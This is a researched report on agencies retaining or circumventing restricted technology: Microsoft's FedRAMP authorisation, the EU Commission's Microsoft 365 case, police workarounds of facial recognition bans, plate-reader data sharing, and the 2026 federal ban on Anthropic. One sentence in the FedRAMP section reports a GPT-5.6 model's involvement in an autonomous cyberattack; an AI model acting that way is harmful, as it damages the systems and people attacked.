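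The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. One of its officials told ProPublica that Bergin had asked the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers, by then chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of Justice and of an assessor that FedRAMP had accredited, but that reasoning would leave FedRAMP's own check with no purpose.

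Rogers also had a personal stake, because she would probably take the blame if hackers got in through an unauthorised product she had approved. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had nothing to do with the review. According to the company, she maintains that FedRAMP took a misguided approach and improperly dismissed her department's evaluation.

Meanwhile GCC High spread to other agencies and to military contractors. The Pentagon requires contractors' cloud services to have FedRAMP authorisation or demonstrate something equivalent. *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, an April 2024 post on a Microsoft blog, told contractors that the product had completed several audits at FedRAMP's "High" level (Wakeman, 2024). Some contractors worried that they would lose work if authorisation never came, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

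Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in summer 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence, but got through only two of GCC High's many services, email and Teams. In those two, the team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

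The team recommended approval anyway. It said that refusal "would impact multiple agencies" that had already adopted GCC High, so authorisation with continued oversight was a "better value". FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 and warned agencies of the service's deficiencies and unknown risks in an attached report.

### What Microsoft and the government say

Microsoft rejects this account. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, called the reporting "flawed" and said that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He described the remaining problems as items on a normal action plan. ProPublica agrees that FedRAMP often attaches conditions, but it is hard to call a review exhaustive when the final team examined two services. Microsoft also says it never received the team's negative findings,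 which Bergin called "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

The Justice Department declined to comment. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to make sure that agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. This role is narrower than the one in the White House's 2024 memorandum, under which FedRAMP was supposed to test suppliers' claims. Even the narrower role doesn't justify the authorisation, since the reviewers' main complaint was that Microsoft had not given them enough information.

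### Capability or switching cost

When the file arrived in April 2020, a refusal would have affected mainly the Justice Department. By late 2024, it would have affected several agencies and much of the defence industry. Microsoft's delay in answering therefore made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse, whether or not Microsoft intended this.

In the decision model, an agency considers only its own switching cost. FedRAMP's reviewers had no use for the product themselves, but other agencies' switching costs influenced them. They had a reasonable argument for approval. Agencies might have kept GCC High even after a refusal, and the conditions attached to the approval at least gave FedRAMP some continuing control. But any supplier can now see that a product with enough users may survive a bad review.

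There is little evidence that GCC High was more capable than its rivals. Justice's specialists thought in 2020 that it could meet the department's security needs, and the department considered the cloud better than its old data centres, but neither judgement compared Microsoft with Amazon or Google. Those two companies supplied the missing detail, which suggests that agencies could have bought a cloud service that reviewers understood. It doesn't show whether the rivals' email and office software would have suited the department as well.

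Capability may therefore have played some part in the original purchase. The 2024 decision is clearer, because the reason given in the summary was that agencies were already using the product, not that they had no alternative.

### The engineers in China

Justice Department rules allowed only US citizens to help run or maintain its IT systems, unless it granted a waiver. The Pentagon barred foreigners from its most sensitive data. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers based in China to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. According to a Justice Department employee, officials there learned from that investigation that China-based engineers had also serviced their department's systems. Microsoft had used the same arrangement for GCC High.

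Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. If it did, the department knew the arrangement conflicted with its rule and should have granted a waiver or refused. Otherwise, the department broke its own rule without knowing, much as the FBI says it did with Landmark.

Three years of questions from FedRAMP's first team, the outside assessors' work and Justice's own review all failed to prevent this. Microsoft had defended the arrangement as "tightly monitored", but soon after the article appeared it announced that it would stop using the engineers for Pentagon work, and it later ended the practice across government systems. Microsoft could apparently do the work without them, so the breach probably had more to do with its convenience or costs than with anything the agencies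 needed.

### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The European Commission also kept a Microsoft product after an adverse finding, but its regulator obtained more in return. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) announced the result of an investigation begun in May 2021. The Commission's contract did not properly specify which personal data Microsoft could collect, or why, and the Commission had not ensured that data leaving Europe would have equivalent protection.

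The decision, dated 8 March 2024, gave the Commission until 9 December to correct this and to stop all data transfers to Microsoft and its partners in countries whose privacy protection the EU had not formally recognised as adequate. The EDPS allowed this time partly to avoid compromising the Commission's ability to do its work. FedRAMP's reviewers had the same worry, but responded by approving the product.

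The Commission and Microsoft each asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. The Commission was also preparing to comply, and sent in its report three days before the deadline. After seven more months of discussion, the head of the EDPS closed the case in July 2025. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, listed what had changed:

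- The contract now specified the types of data and the purposes, and gave Microsoft binding instructions.
- It limited transfers to named countries.
- Microsoft had finished a project to keep more of its European customers' data in Europe, and had changed how it provided the service to the Commission.

The Commission offered the improved terms to other EU institutions, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025).

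Some transfers to countries without recognised protection took place after 9 December 2024, although the original order had required the Commission to suspend them all. Wiewiórowski accepted that these were limited and occasional, and that a legal exception for important public interests could cover such transfers. The EDPS also cautioned that it had not checked the Commission's compliance with the rest of the data protection regulation.

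Critics thought the EDPS had settled for too little. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* cited a Microsoft France executive's admission under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French permission. An American court can order Microsoft to hand over data even if a contract forbids it.

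Even so, the Commission's use of the product changed, perhaps mainly because the Commission itself was under pressure. The EDPS could give it binding orders, so it had to get better terms from Microsoft. In Washington, the pressure was on the reviewers, and it came from the Justice Department, which had already approved GCC High. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FedRAMP, because Microsoft can rewrite a contract much more easily than it can untangle old code.

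### AI tools in the same programme

AI companies now sell to agencies through FedRAMP, which renamed its authorisations "certifications" in May 2026. FedRAMP began giving some AI services priority in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to those services that September, according to its record of changes. Its faster process, called 20x, relies more on automated evidence of security and less on written descriptions. The table uses figures from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

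| Product | Status under 20x in early November 2026 | Closest older level |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Full Class C certification, the first under the new rules | Moderate |
| ChatGPT | Pilot Class C certification | Moderate |
| Gemini for Government | Pilot Class B certification | Low |
| Anthropic's product | In process | None yet |

FedRAMP reviewed several of the AI tools early, unlike GCC High. It also planned to assess the first three priority services itself. This would remove the conflict of interest that arises when suppliers pay their assessors, but it would mean that FedRAMP checks its own work.

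Other conditions are similar to those for GCC High. FedRAMP (2025) told its board that OMB expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly, and described its task as "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". The discounts come from agreements that GSA negotiates for the whole government. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared them with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered agencies earlier in the decade, and warned that there is no such thing as a free lunch. Low prices attract users, and a tool is hard to remove once people use it, as the Pentagon found when it tried to take Anthropic's Claude out of military systems. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, reported that GSA had agreed by August 2026 to extend some of the discounts.

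Agencies can also commit to a supplier before FedRAMP has finished its review. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a supplier does not need an existing certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This lets new companies compete, but a department that has already chosen a supplier has a reason to want that supplier to pass the review, as Justice did.

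AI products also change quickly after approval. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 models reached government users through the already authorised ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. FedRAMP has a procedure for suppliers to report significant changes, but its reviews mainly cover how a service protects data, so an agency should not treat a certificate as evidence of how the latest model behaves.

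ProPublica found that by early 2026 the Trump administration's cuts had left FedRAMP with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP still completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to its own timeline. If 24 people each worked 1,800 hours a year on nothing but reviews, they could spend 300 hours on each of 144 products, less than the 480 hours the first GCC High team spent without finishing its review.

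Automation may make that comparison too pessimistic, and FedRAMP's *Getting Support* says the programme kept only highly technical staff. But capacity was already a problem in the 2025 pilot of 20x. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the programme reviewed 13 of 26 complete applications during that phase, and blames unexpected demand and a government shutdown. In summer 2026 Waterman wrote that his office needed experienced technical staff and that federal hiring was "terribly broken". GSA put him on leave for several weeks over his criticism of hiring preferences for veterans, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026).

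GSA expects agencies to judge the remaining risks, but some are poorly equipped to do so. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

FedRAMP still penalises suppliers. In July 2026 it emailed the security contacts for every certified service and began the process of revoking certification for the ten that never answered, according to its public notice. This test, which 99% of services passed, was far easier than explaining where data is encrypted.

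It would help to know which AI tools have already spread too widely for FedRAMP to refuse them. FedRAMP says that agencies across government use products with pilot certificates, but that it lacks the data to show this. In the same month as the email test, it stopped publishing figures on how many agencies reuse each authorisation.

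## Facial recognition and licence-plate searches under local bans: what search records show

A detective who wants another force to run a facial recognition search has to send it a photograph, usually by email. Reporters and campaigners have used these emails, along with search logs and reports to city councils, to count how often police got around local bans. They have counted few facial recognition searches and a very large number of licence-plate searches. This is partly because plate-reader software logs every search, while an informal request between detectives is recorded only if they put it in writing.

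### Which bans allowed outside help

By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had banned police facial recognition, according to a trade association's count reported in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. Some of the bans stopped police from running searches themselves but let them use results from searches someone else ran. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 bans in early 2021 and found officials in six cities who interpreted their rules this way. The table lists those six cities, followed by three where later records show what police did.

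| City | Results from outside the force |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Allowed if another government body runs the technology |
| Boston | Allowed from other agencies, according to a councillor's aide |
| Alameda, California | Allowed from the FBI in a crime spree, according to a city manager's deputy |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Allowed from businesses too, according to the police |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Allowed from other police but not from businesses, according to the police |
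| Northampton, Massachusetts | Allowed from both, according to the police chief, but from neither, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer |
| San Francisco | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
| Austin | Forbidden, unless the city manager approves it in a case of imminent danger |
| New Orleans (2022 ordinance) | Allowed for specific violent crimes, but not for general surveillance |

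Pittsburgh's ban, passed in 2020, "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government body runs. Before the vote, council member Ricky Burgess warned his colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. He called the bill "window dressing" but voted for it. Pittsburgh police say they do not use the technology, but a detective could send a photograph to the state police for a facial recognition search without breaking the ban. The drafters probably did not overlook this, since Burgess had described it to them. Such clauses will matter more if the Department of Homeland Security carries out its plan to give local police the face-scanning technology that immigration agents use.

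### San Francisco

San Francisco's ban took effect in July 2019. In February 2023 the police told the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, that two officers on the same task force had broken it. The officers had asked a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City to search for suspects in two robberies, an assault and a stabbing. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) listed four requests, one covering two cases. MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post counted these as five searches, while Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported six admitted breaches. None of the searches in the police report found a match.

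The dates help show whether the officers were unaware of the ban or defied it. One officer made the requests in May 2020, four months before the department first trained staff on the ban. The other asked in June 2021, five months after the whole force was told in a bulletin that it was unlawful to obtain or use such results, even from outside the city. The intelligence centre found nothing, and six days later this officer asked Daly City.

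The permitted method worked better in that case. The officer had also circulated the suspect's picture to other police, and a San Francisco officer recognised him. This led to an arrest without facial recognition, though one case isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

San Francisco police record more than 2,000 robberies in a typical year, so five searches in three and a half years is very few. If the count is nearly complete, the ban mostly worked.

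It may be far from complete. Mike Sena, who runs the intelligence centre, told The Markup that his staff run a facial recognition search whenever they receive an identification request. Police can therefore get a search without asking for one, by sending the centre a "be on the lookout" flier. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that he had seen evidence that police commonly did this. A police spokesman called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in 2020, the centre responded to a police bulletin about a gunman by sending police a name it had found through facial recognition. The police said that their own officers had already recognised him.

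In July 2024 the privacy group Secure Justice sued San Francisco, alleging that officers' emails revealed further searches that the police had left out of their annual reports (KALW, 2024). The San Francisco Administrative Code requires those reports to list violations of the city's policies on each technology. The police department's online list includes only one report on facial recognition, from February 2023, which could mean that the breaches stopped or that the police stopped reporting them.

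The police investigated the two officers but would not say whether they had disciplined them, and the city imposed no penalty on the department. Since then, San Francisco has mostly loosened its oversight of surveillance. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police acquire surveillance equipment before seeking approval, as long as they seek it within a year. People affected by a violation can still sue if the city fails to correct it within 30 days of a written notice, and the San Francisco Administrative Code requires the city to pay their legal costs if they win. In September 2025 three supervisors introduced a bill to end those payments, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

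In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among other changes, reduced the city's surveillance audits from once a year to once every five years, according to Mission Local (2026). In the model based on Becker's work, less frequent audits weaken the ban without changing its wording, because violations are less likely to be discovered. Secure Justice's lawsuit was still under way that month, according to 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026).

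### Austin

Austin's council passed its ban in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. To close the gap that Pittsburgh left open, the council also tried to stop city staff from using "information obtained" from facial recognition. But emails MacMillan obtained show that Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had a Clearview AI account. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of the searches. It wasn't clear whether anyone had asked for the other seven.

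One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around. One detective emailed him to say that the robbery unit had recommended him. This openness suggests that the detectives had come to see breaking the ban as normal, or did not know about it, more than it suggests a secret scheme.

Some of the searches seem to have worked. An Austin officer replied to one set of pictures, "That's him! Thank you very much," and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search identified a man as a suspect in an armed robbery. He told MacMillan that he was innocent and asked why the police didn't have to follow the law as he did. Both men were awaiting trial when the article appeared.

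Austin's 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024 average fewer than one a month, in a city of nearly a million people. New Orleans has less than half Austin's population, but its police made 19 requests in 2023 under an ordinance that allowed them. This crude comparison suggests that Austin's ban prevented many searches, though not all.

As in San Francisco, the true number could be higher, because requests made by phone would not appear in emails and Austin had no search log of its own to check. When the journalist Todd Feathers asked Austin police for their logs, they replied "No Responsive Documents" (*Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics (Austin Police Department)*), an answer a force can truthfully give if it borrows a neighbour's tool.

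Clearview's own controls didn't help much. The company forbids customers from sharing their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it said it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer appears to have copied the pictures into emails instead.

After the exposure, Austin's police said that neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches, and began an internal review. The council later tightened its control of surveillance more generally. In June 2025, after an audit and public opposition, the city prepared to switch off its plate readers, including software in more than 500 police vehicles (Community Impact, 2025). In February 2026 the council approved the framework of a law called the TRUST Act, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework for how city*. The city's draft covered both facial recognition and plate readers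 (City of Austin, 2026). Citizen Portal's *Austin Council adopts 'Trust Act' to add privacy reviews for city surveillance*, a machine-written meeting summary, gives 23 April as the date of final adoption.

### New Orleans

Police in New Orleans had more to gain from a restricted tool because the permitted one was slow and seldom helped. City officials said for years that New Orleans did not use facial recognition, until the ACLU of Louisiana obtained emails showing that city police had been requesting searches from a state police centre since 2018. The city council banned the technology in December 2020. Violent crime then rose, the police force shrank, and officials lost enthusiasm for the ban, according to Verite News (2023).

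In July 2022 the council relaxed the ban. Detectives investigating a violent crime could send a still photograph to the state centre, but only with a supervisor's permission and after trying every other method. At least two examiners had to agree on a match, and the police had to report their searches to the council. The ordinance still forbade using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public.

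Only one of the 19 requests in 2023 produced a match that helped investigators, according to a federal audit described in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Several investigators told the auditors that delays and the low chance of a match had discouraged them from asking again. Rafael Goyeneche, who heads a local crime commission, said in WWL's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust?* that the low use was partly by design, because the technology was meant as "a tool of last resort".

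Meanwhile, officers were getting live alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. More than 200 of its cameras, many of them on bars and hotels, compared passers-by's faces with a watch list. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement. In its Facebook posts, Project NOLA linked its facial recognition cameras to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The permitted route through the state centre had led to an arrest in only one case since October 2022.

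This is good evidence of capability pressure, because both tools were in use in the same city at the same time and investigators had complained about the permitted one. But the number 34 comes from a group promoting its own cameras. Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his matches, which would make the number too low, but a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role. Nobody outside the group can check how many people the software misidentified. At least four of those arrested faced only nonviolent charges, so the ordinance would not have let detectives search for them. Some of the gap in performance also came from the state centre's safeguards, which slowed it by requiring two people to check each match.

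Officers didn't mention facial recognition in most of the arrest reports that the Post examined. The police also left all of these cases out of their required reports to the council, so the council had no way of knowing that police were mainly using the technology in a way it had not approved.

Some officials argue that the police complied with the ordinance. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared an alert from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. The ordinance does let police accept facial recognition evidence that a third party volunteers, so the argument has some basis. But officers had installed an app that sent them alerts continuously, and detectives had in many cases asked Lagarde for help finding or identifying someone. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), law professor Ryan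 Calo said the arrangement looked like a "shell game" for avoiding the constitutional limits on police tracking.

The cameras may also conflict with a federal rule. Several look nearly identical to models from Dahua, a Chinese company whose products Congress has banned federal agencies from using, and some officers had installed a Dahua app. The law also forbids anyone from spending federal funds on them. New Orleans receives federal funds but doesn't pay Project NOLA, so the city may not have broken that rule.

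Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the app's alerts in April 2025, after a captain had questioned them and two months after the Post began requesting records. Lagarde's staff kept passing information to police by phone, text and email, and that December he said he was still sending them "unsolicited" tips.

Emails described in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) show that some officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde as late as November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, the researcher who obtained the emails, filed a complaint. The police dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco's police had called the same kind of request a violation.

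The council considered approving live facial recognition after the fact. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) described a proposal to allow it for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The proposal did not pass. One objection was that Louisiana makes it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from immigration authorities, so the city might have been unable to keep the system from being used for deportations. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own system, under public control. Without a new law or a clearer ban, the private system stayed in place.

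### Clearview AI and BriefCam in national police forces

Data protection regulators can demand records that reporters can only request. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, which had at first denied using Clearview. In June 2021 the commissioner concluded that the force had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview had gathered unlawfully. The force disagreed that the Act required it to check how a supplier got its data, but accepted the commissioner's recommendations.

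The force had said it used Clearview mainly to identify victims of online child sexual abuse. The commissioner found hundreds of searches, but only about 6% appeared to be connected with identifying victims. The force could not account for about 85%, though some of those may have been tests or serious investigations.

Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 because employees had used Clearview without authorisation and the force had not assessed the privacy risks. The authority ordered the force to train its staff and to notify the people whose data it had sent to Clearview, where secrecy rules allowed. As with the American agencies that GAO surveyed, individual staff had started using the tool before their leaders had decided whether to allow it.

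BriefCam is a program that searches recorded video for people or vehicles by features such as clothing or colour, and it can also match faces. The investigative outlet Disclose reported in November 2023 that France's national police had used it since 2015 without declaring it to the privacy regulator, the CNIL. A year later, the CNIL found that the police had used video analysis software for years without the required paperwork, but it found only one use of the face-matching function, in a criminal investigation. The regulator gave the interior ministry formal notice to comply. Buying software that can recognise faces is therefore weak evidence that police used it for that purpose, although having the software makes a later breach easy.

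### Licence-plate readers in Washington State

Automated plate readers photograph passing cars and store each plate with the time and place. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, lets police forces search data from one another's cameras. Washington State law bars local police from using resources for civil immigration enforcement, so they risk breaking it if they share this data with immigration agents.

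The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights requested Flock records from 48 Washington State law enforcement agencies and received them from more than 30. Its report *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) identified three ways federal agents got the data.

| Access | How it works | What the records showed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | A local force shares its cameras directly with the Border Patrol | At least eight agencies did this |
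| Back door | The Border Patrol searches cameras that the force never explicitly agreed to share with it | At least ten police departments |
| Side door | A local officer runs a search on behalf of federal agents | Two searches by the Yakima County sheriff's office gave "ICE" as the reason, and several forces ran searches for other federal agencies |

The police departments in the second row may not have known. Flock admitted that it had run a pilot programme with border agencies and had given inaccurate information about it. Another possible explanation is that a single checkbox in the settings opens a force's cameras to searches from across the country. The Renton police department's settings listed 91 organisations that shared cameras with it, but its own searches covered up to 6,511 networks. An administrator looking at that list could easily have misunderstood who was sharing what with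 whom.

Capability pressure explains little of this. The Border Patrol presumably wanted the data because it was useful, but the state law binds the local police, who gained nothing obvious by letting border agents search their cameras. They may have accepted wide sharing because it also let them search other forces' cameras. Three agencies (Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County) had no recorded searches by the Border Patrol or by other police for immigration purposes. All three appear to have given access only to agencies within the state, so a force could keep its cameras and still follow the law.

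Flock's logs record who searched, when, and for what stated reason, but not what the search found. That is still much more than anyone has for facial recognition in Austin. Officers type the reason themselves, and many write only "investigation", so counting entries that mention immigration will miss some immigration searches. Border Patrol gave reasons such as drug trafficking for some of its searches, and the state law may not restrict those searches. Several cities refused to release their logs, and Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the report and so had no records to disclose.

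The logs can also overstate how often people decided to break the rules. 48 Hills reported that out-of-state agencies had searched San Francisco's plate data more than 1.6 million times, although California law forbids such sharing. At least 19 of the searches were related to ICE. One query can cover thousands of networks at once, so most of the searches probably came from officers who weren't thinking about San Francisco. A police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper queries of the database over the previous year. That count is a better guide to deliberate misuse, though some of those queries may have been mistakes.

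### Unsolved crimes and elected councils

Police and their supporters argue that these rules protect criminals. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," said Sena, whose intelligence centre also serves forces without a ban. In New Orleans, council member Eugene Green, who sponsored the proposal to allow live facial recognition, pointed to two suspects who he said were off the streets only because of the technology. Police used Project NOLA's cameras in the hunt for ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, a month after Kirkpatrick paused the alerts.

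The argument has some force, particularly in New Orleans, but none of these officials said how many crimes went unsolved because of a ban. The five San Francisco searches found nobody, and Louisiana's state centre helped in one of 19 cases. After an attacker killed 14 people on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, New Orleans commissioned a review of its policing. The reviewers advised the city to explore drones and threat-prediction systems, but did not recommend facial recognition.

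Opponents reply that elected councils had already weighed safety against privacy, and that a detective has no authority to weigh them again. Police who think a council got it wrong can ask it to reconsider. Such requests have some chance of success, since New Orleans relaxed its ban within two years and San Francisco's voters gave the police more freedom in 2024. Austin's officers could also have asked the city manager for permission when danger was imminent. Agaro (2025) argued in *Project Dystopia* that New Orleans should respond to the breaches by restoring its 2020 ban, because police who had ignored modest limits had not earned wider powers.

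The two sides also disagree about what better software would change. By 2025 reporters had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches, and several councils gave errors and racial bias as reasons for their bans. More accurate software would weaken that objection, but not the objection to tracking itself. When San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, Brian Hofer, who now runs Secure Justice, told Fortune (2019) that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". If he is right, the case for a ban grows stronger as the software improves, but agencies also become more tempted to break it.

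## Claude and Mythos after the 2026 federal ban: reports, memos and court rulings

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Less than two months later, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying agency, was using a new Anthropic model called Mythos. By then a judge had suspended most of the ban, and White House officials were themselves discussing Mythos with the company, so it is less clear than it first appears that the NSA broke a ban to get a better tool.

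### A contract dispute over two uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets by itself.

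That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they wanted an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse a tool on those terms,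 and Anthropic could just as reasonably refuse to supply a model for a job it thought the model would do badly.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause and made two threats that are hard to reconcile. The department might declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national security, and take Claude without the limits.

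The department was more dependent on Claude than Hegseth implied. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. Negotiating officials usually play down how much they need the other side, so the admission is fairly credible. It is still one person's opinion, and "just behind" suggests a small gap.

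### The order, the memo and the first weeks

Trump announced the ban in a social media post on 27 February. He told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that boycott.

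On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations under different statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo giving every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Accounts date the memo to 5 or 6 March, which puts the deadline at the start of September. The memo allowed exemptions where "no viable alternative exists", so an official who grants one has to compare the tool with its rivals. The budget office's AI rules don't require that comparison for a waiver. A granted exemption would therefore be unusually good evidence of a capability gap, but none is public.

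| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump bans Anthropic's products across the government | His public post |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs two supply-chain risk designations | Signed documents |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon sets a 180-day deadline and allows exemptions | Memo |
| 26 March | A California judge suspends Trump's ban and one designation | Court order |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force | Court order |
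| April | The NSA and NASA begin using Mythos | News reports |
| June | The government restricts two Anthropic models through export controls, then lifts the controls a few weeks later | Government action |
| July | The cybersecurity agency CISA uses Mythos to audit government code | Unnamed sources |
| 27 August | The California judge rules against the government | Court order |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says about 90% of classified work has moved off Anthropic | Named official |
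| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation, 2–1 | Court opinion |
| 5 October | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products | Pentagon statement, through the press |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | Court filing |

Most civilian agencies did not wait for the six months to run out. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal workforce, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and the Treasury's staff lost access within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services was disabling its version of Claude, and on 2 March managers told staff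 to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

These agencies gave up a very capable AI model within days, some before they knew what would replace it. In the model based on Becker's work, an agency behaves this way when switching is easy and it expects swift punishment for disobeying. The president had issued the order himself, and several agency heads publicly announced their compliance. Emails and alerts of this kind show what agencies ordered, but not whether individual employees kept using Claude through private accounts.

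### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designation it was challenging in Washington was made under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, and the other under section 3252 of title 10. The difference matters when determining which rules bound an agency on a given day.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. Her order left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. National Review's opinion article *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says the administration reportedly obeyed and let employees and contractors keep using Claude. A court had therefore permitted some of the use that looked like defiance of the ban.

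On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, which stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced the order. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war.

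In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found almost no support for the section 3252 designation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after the public announcements. This broke the Pentagon's own regulations, which required an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was the under secretary for research and was negotiating the contract at the time. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would be enough. He stated that none would, but the file does not discuss any such measure.

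Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The government did not dispute this, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

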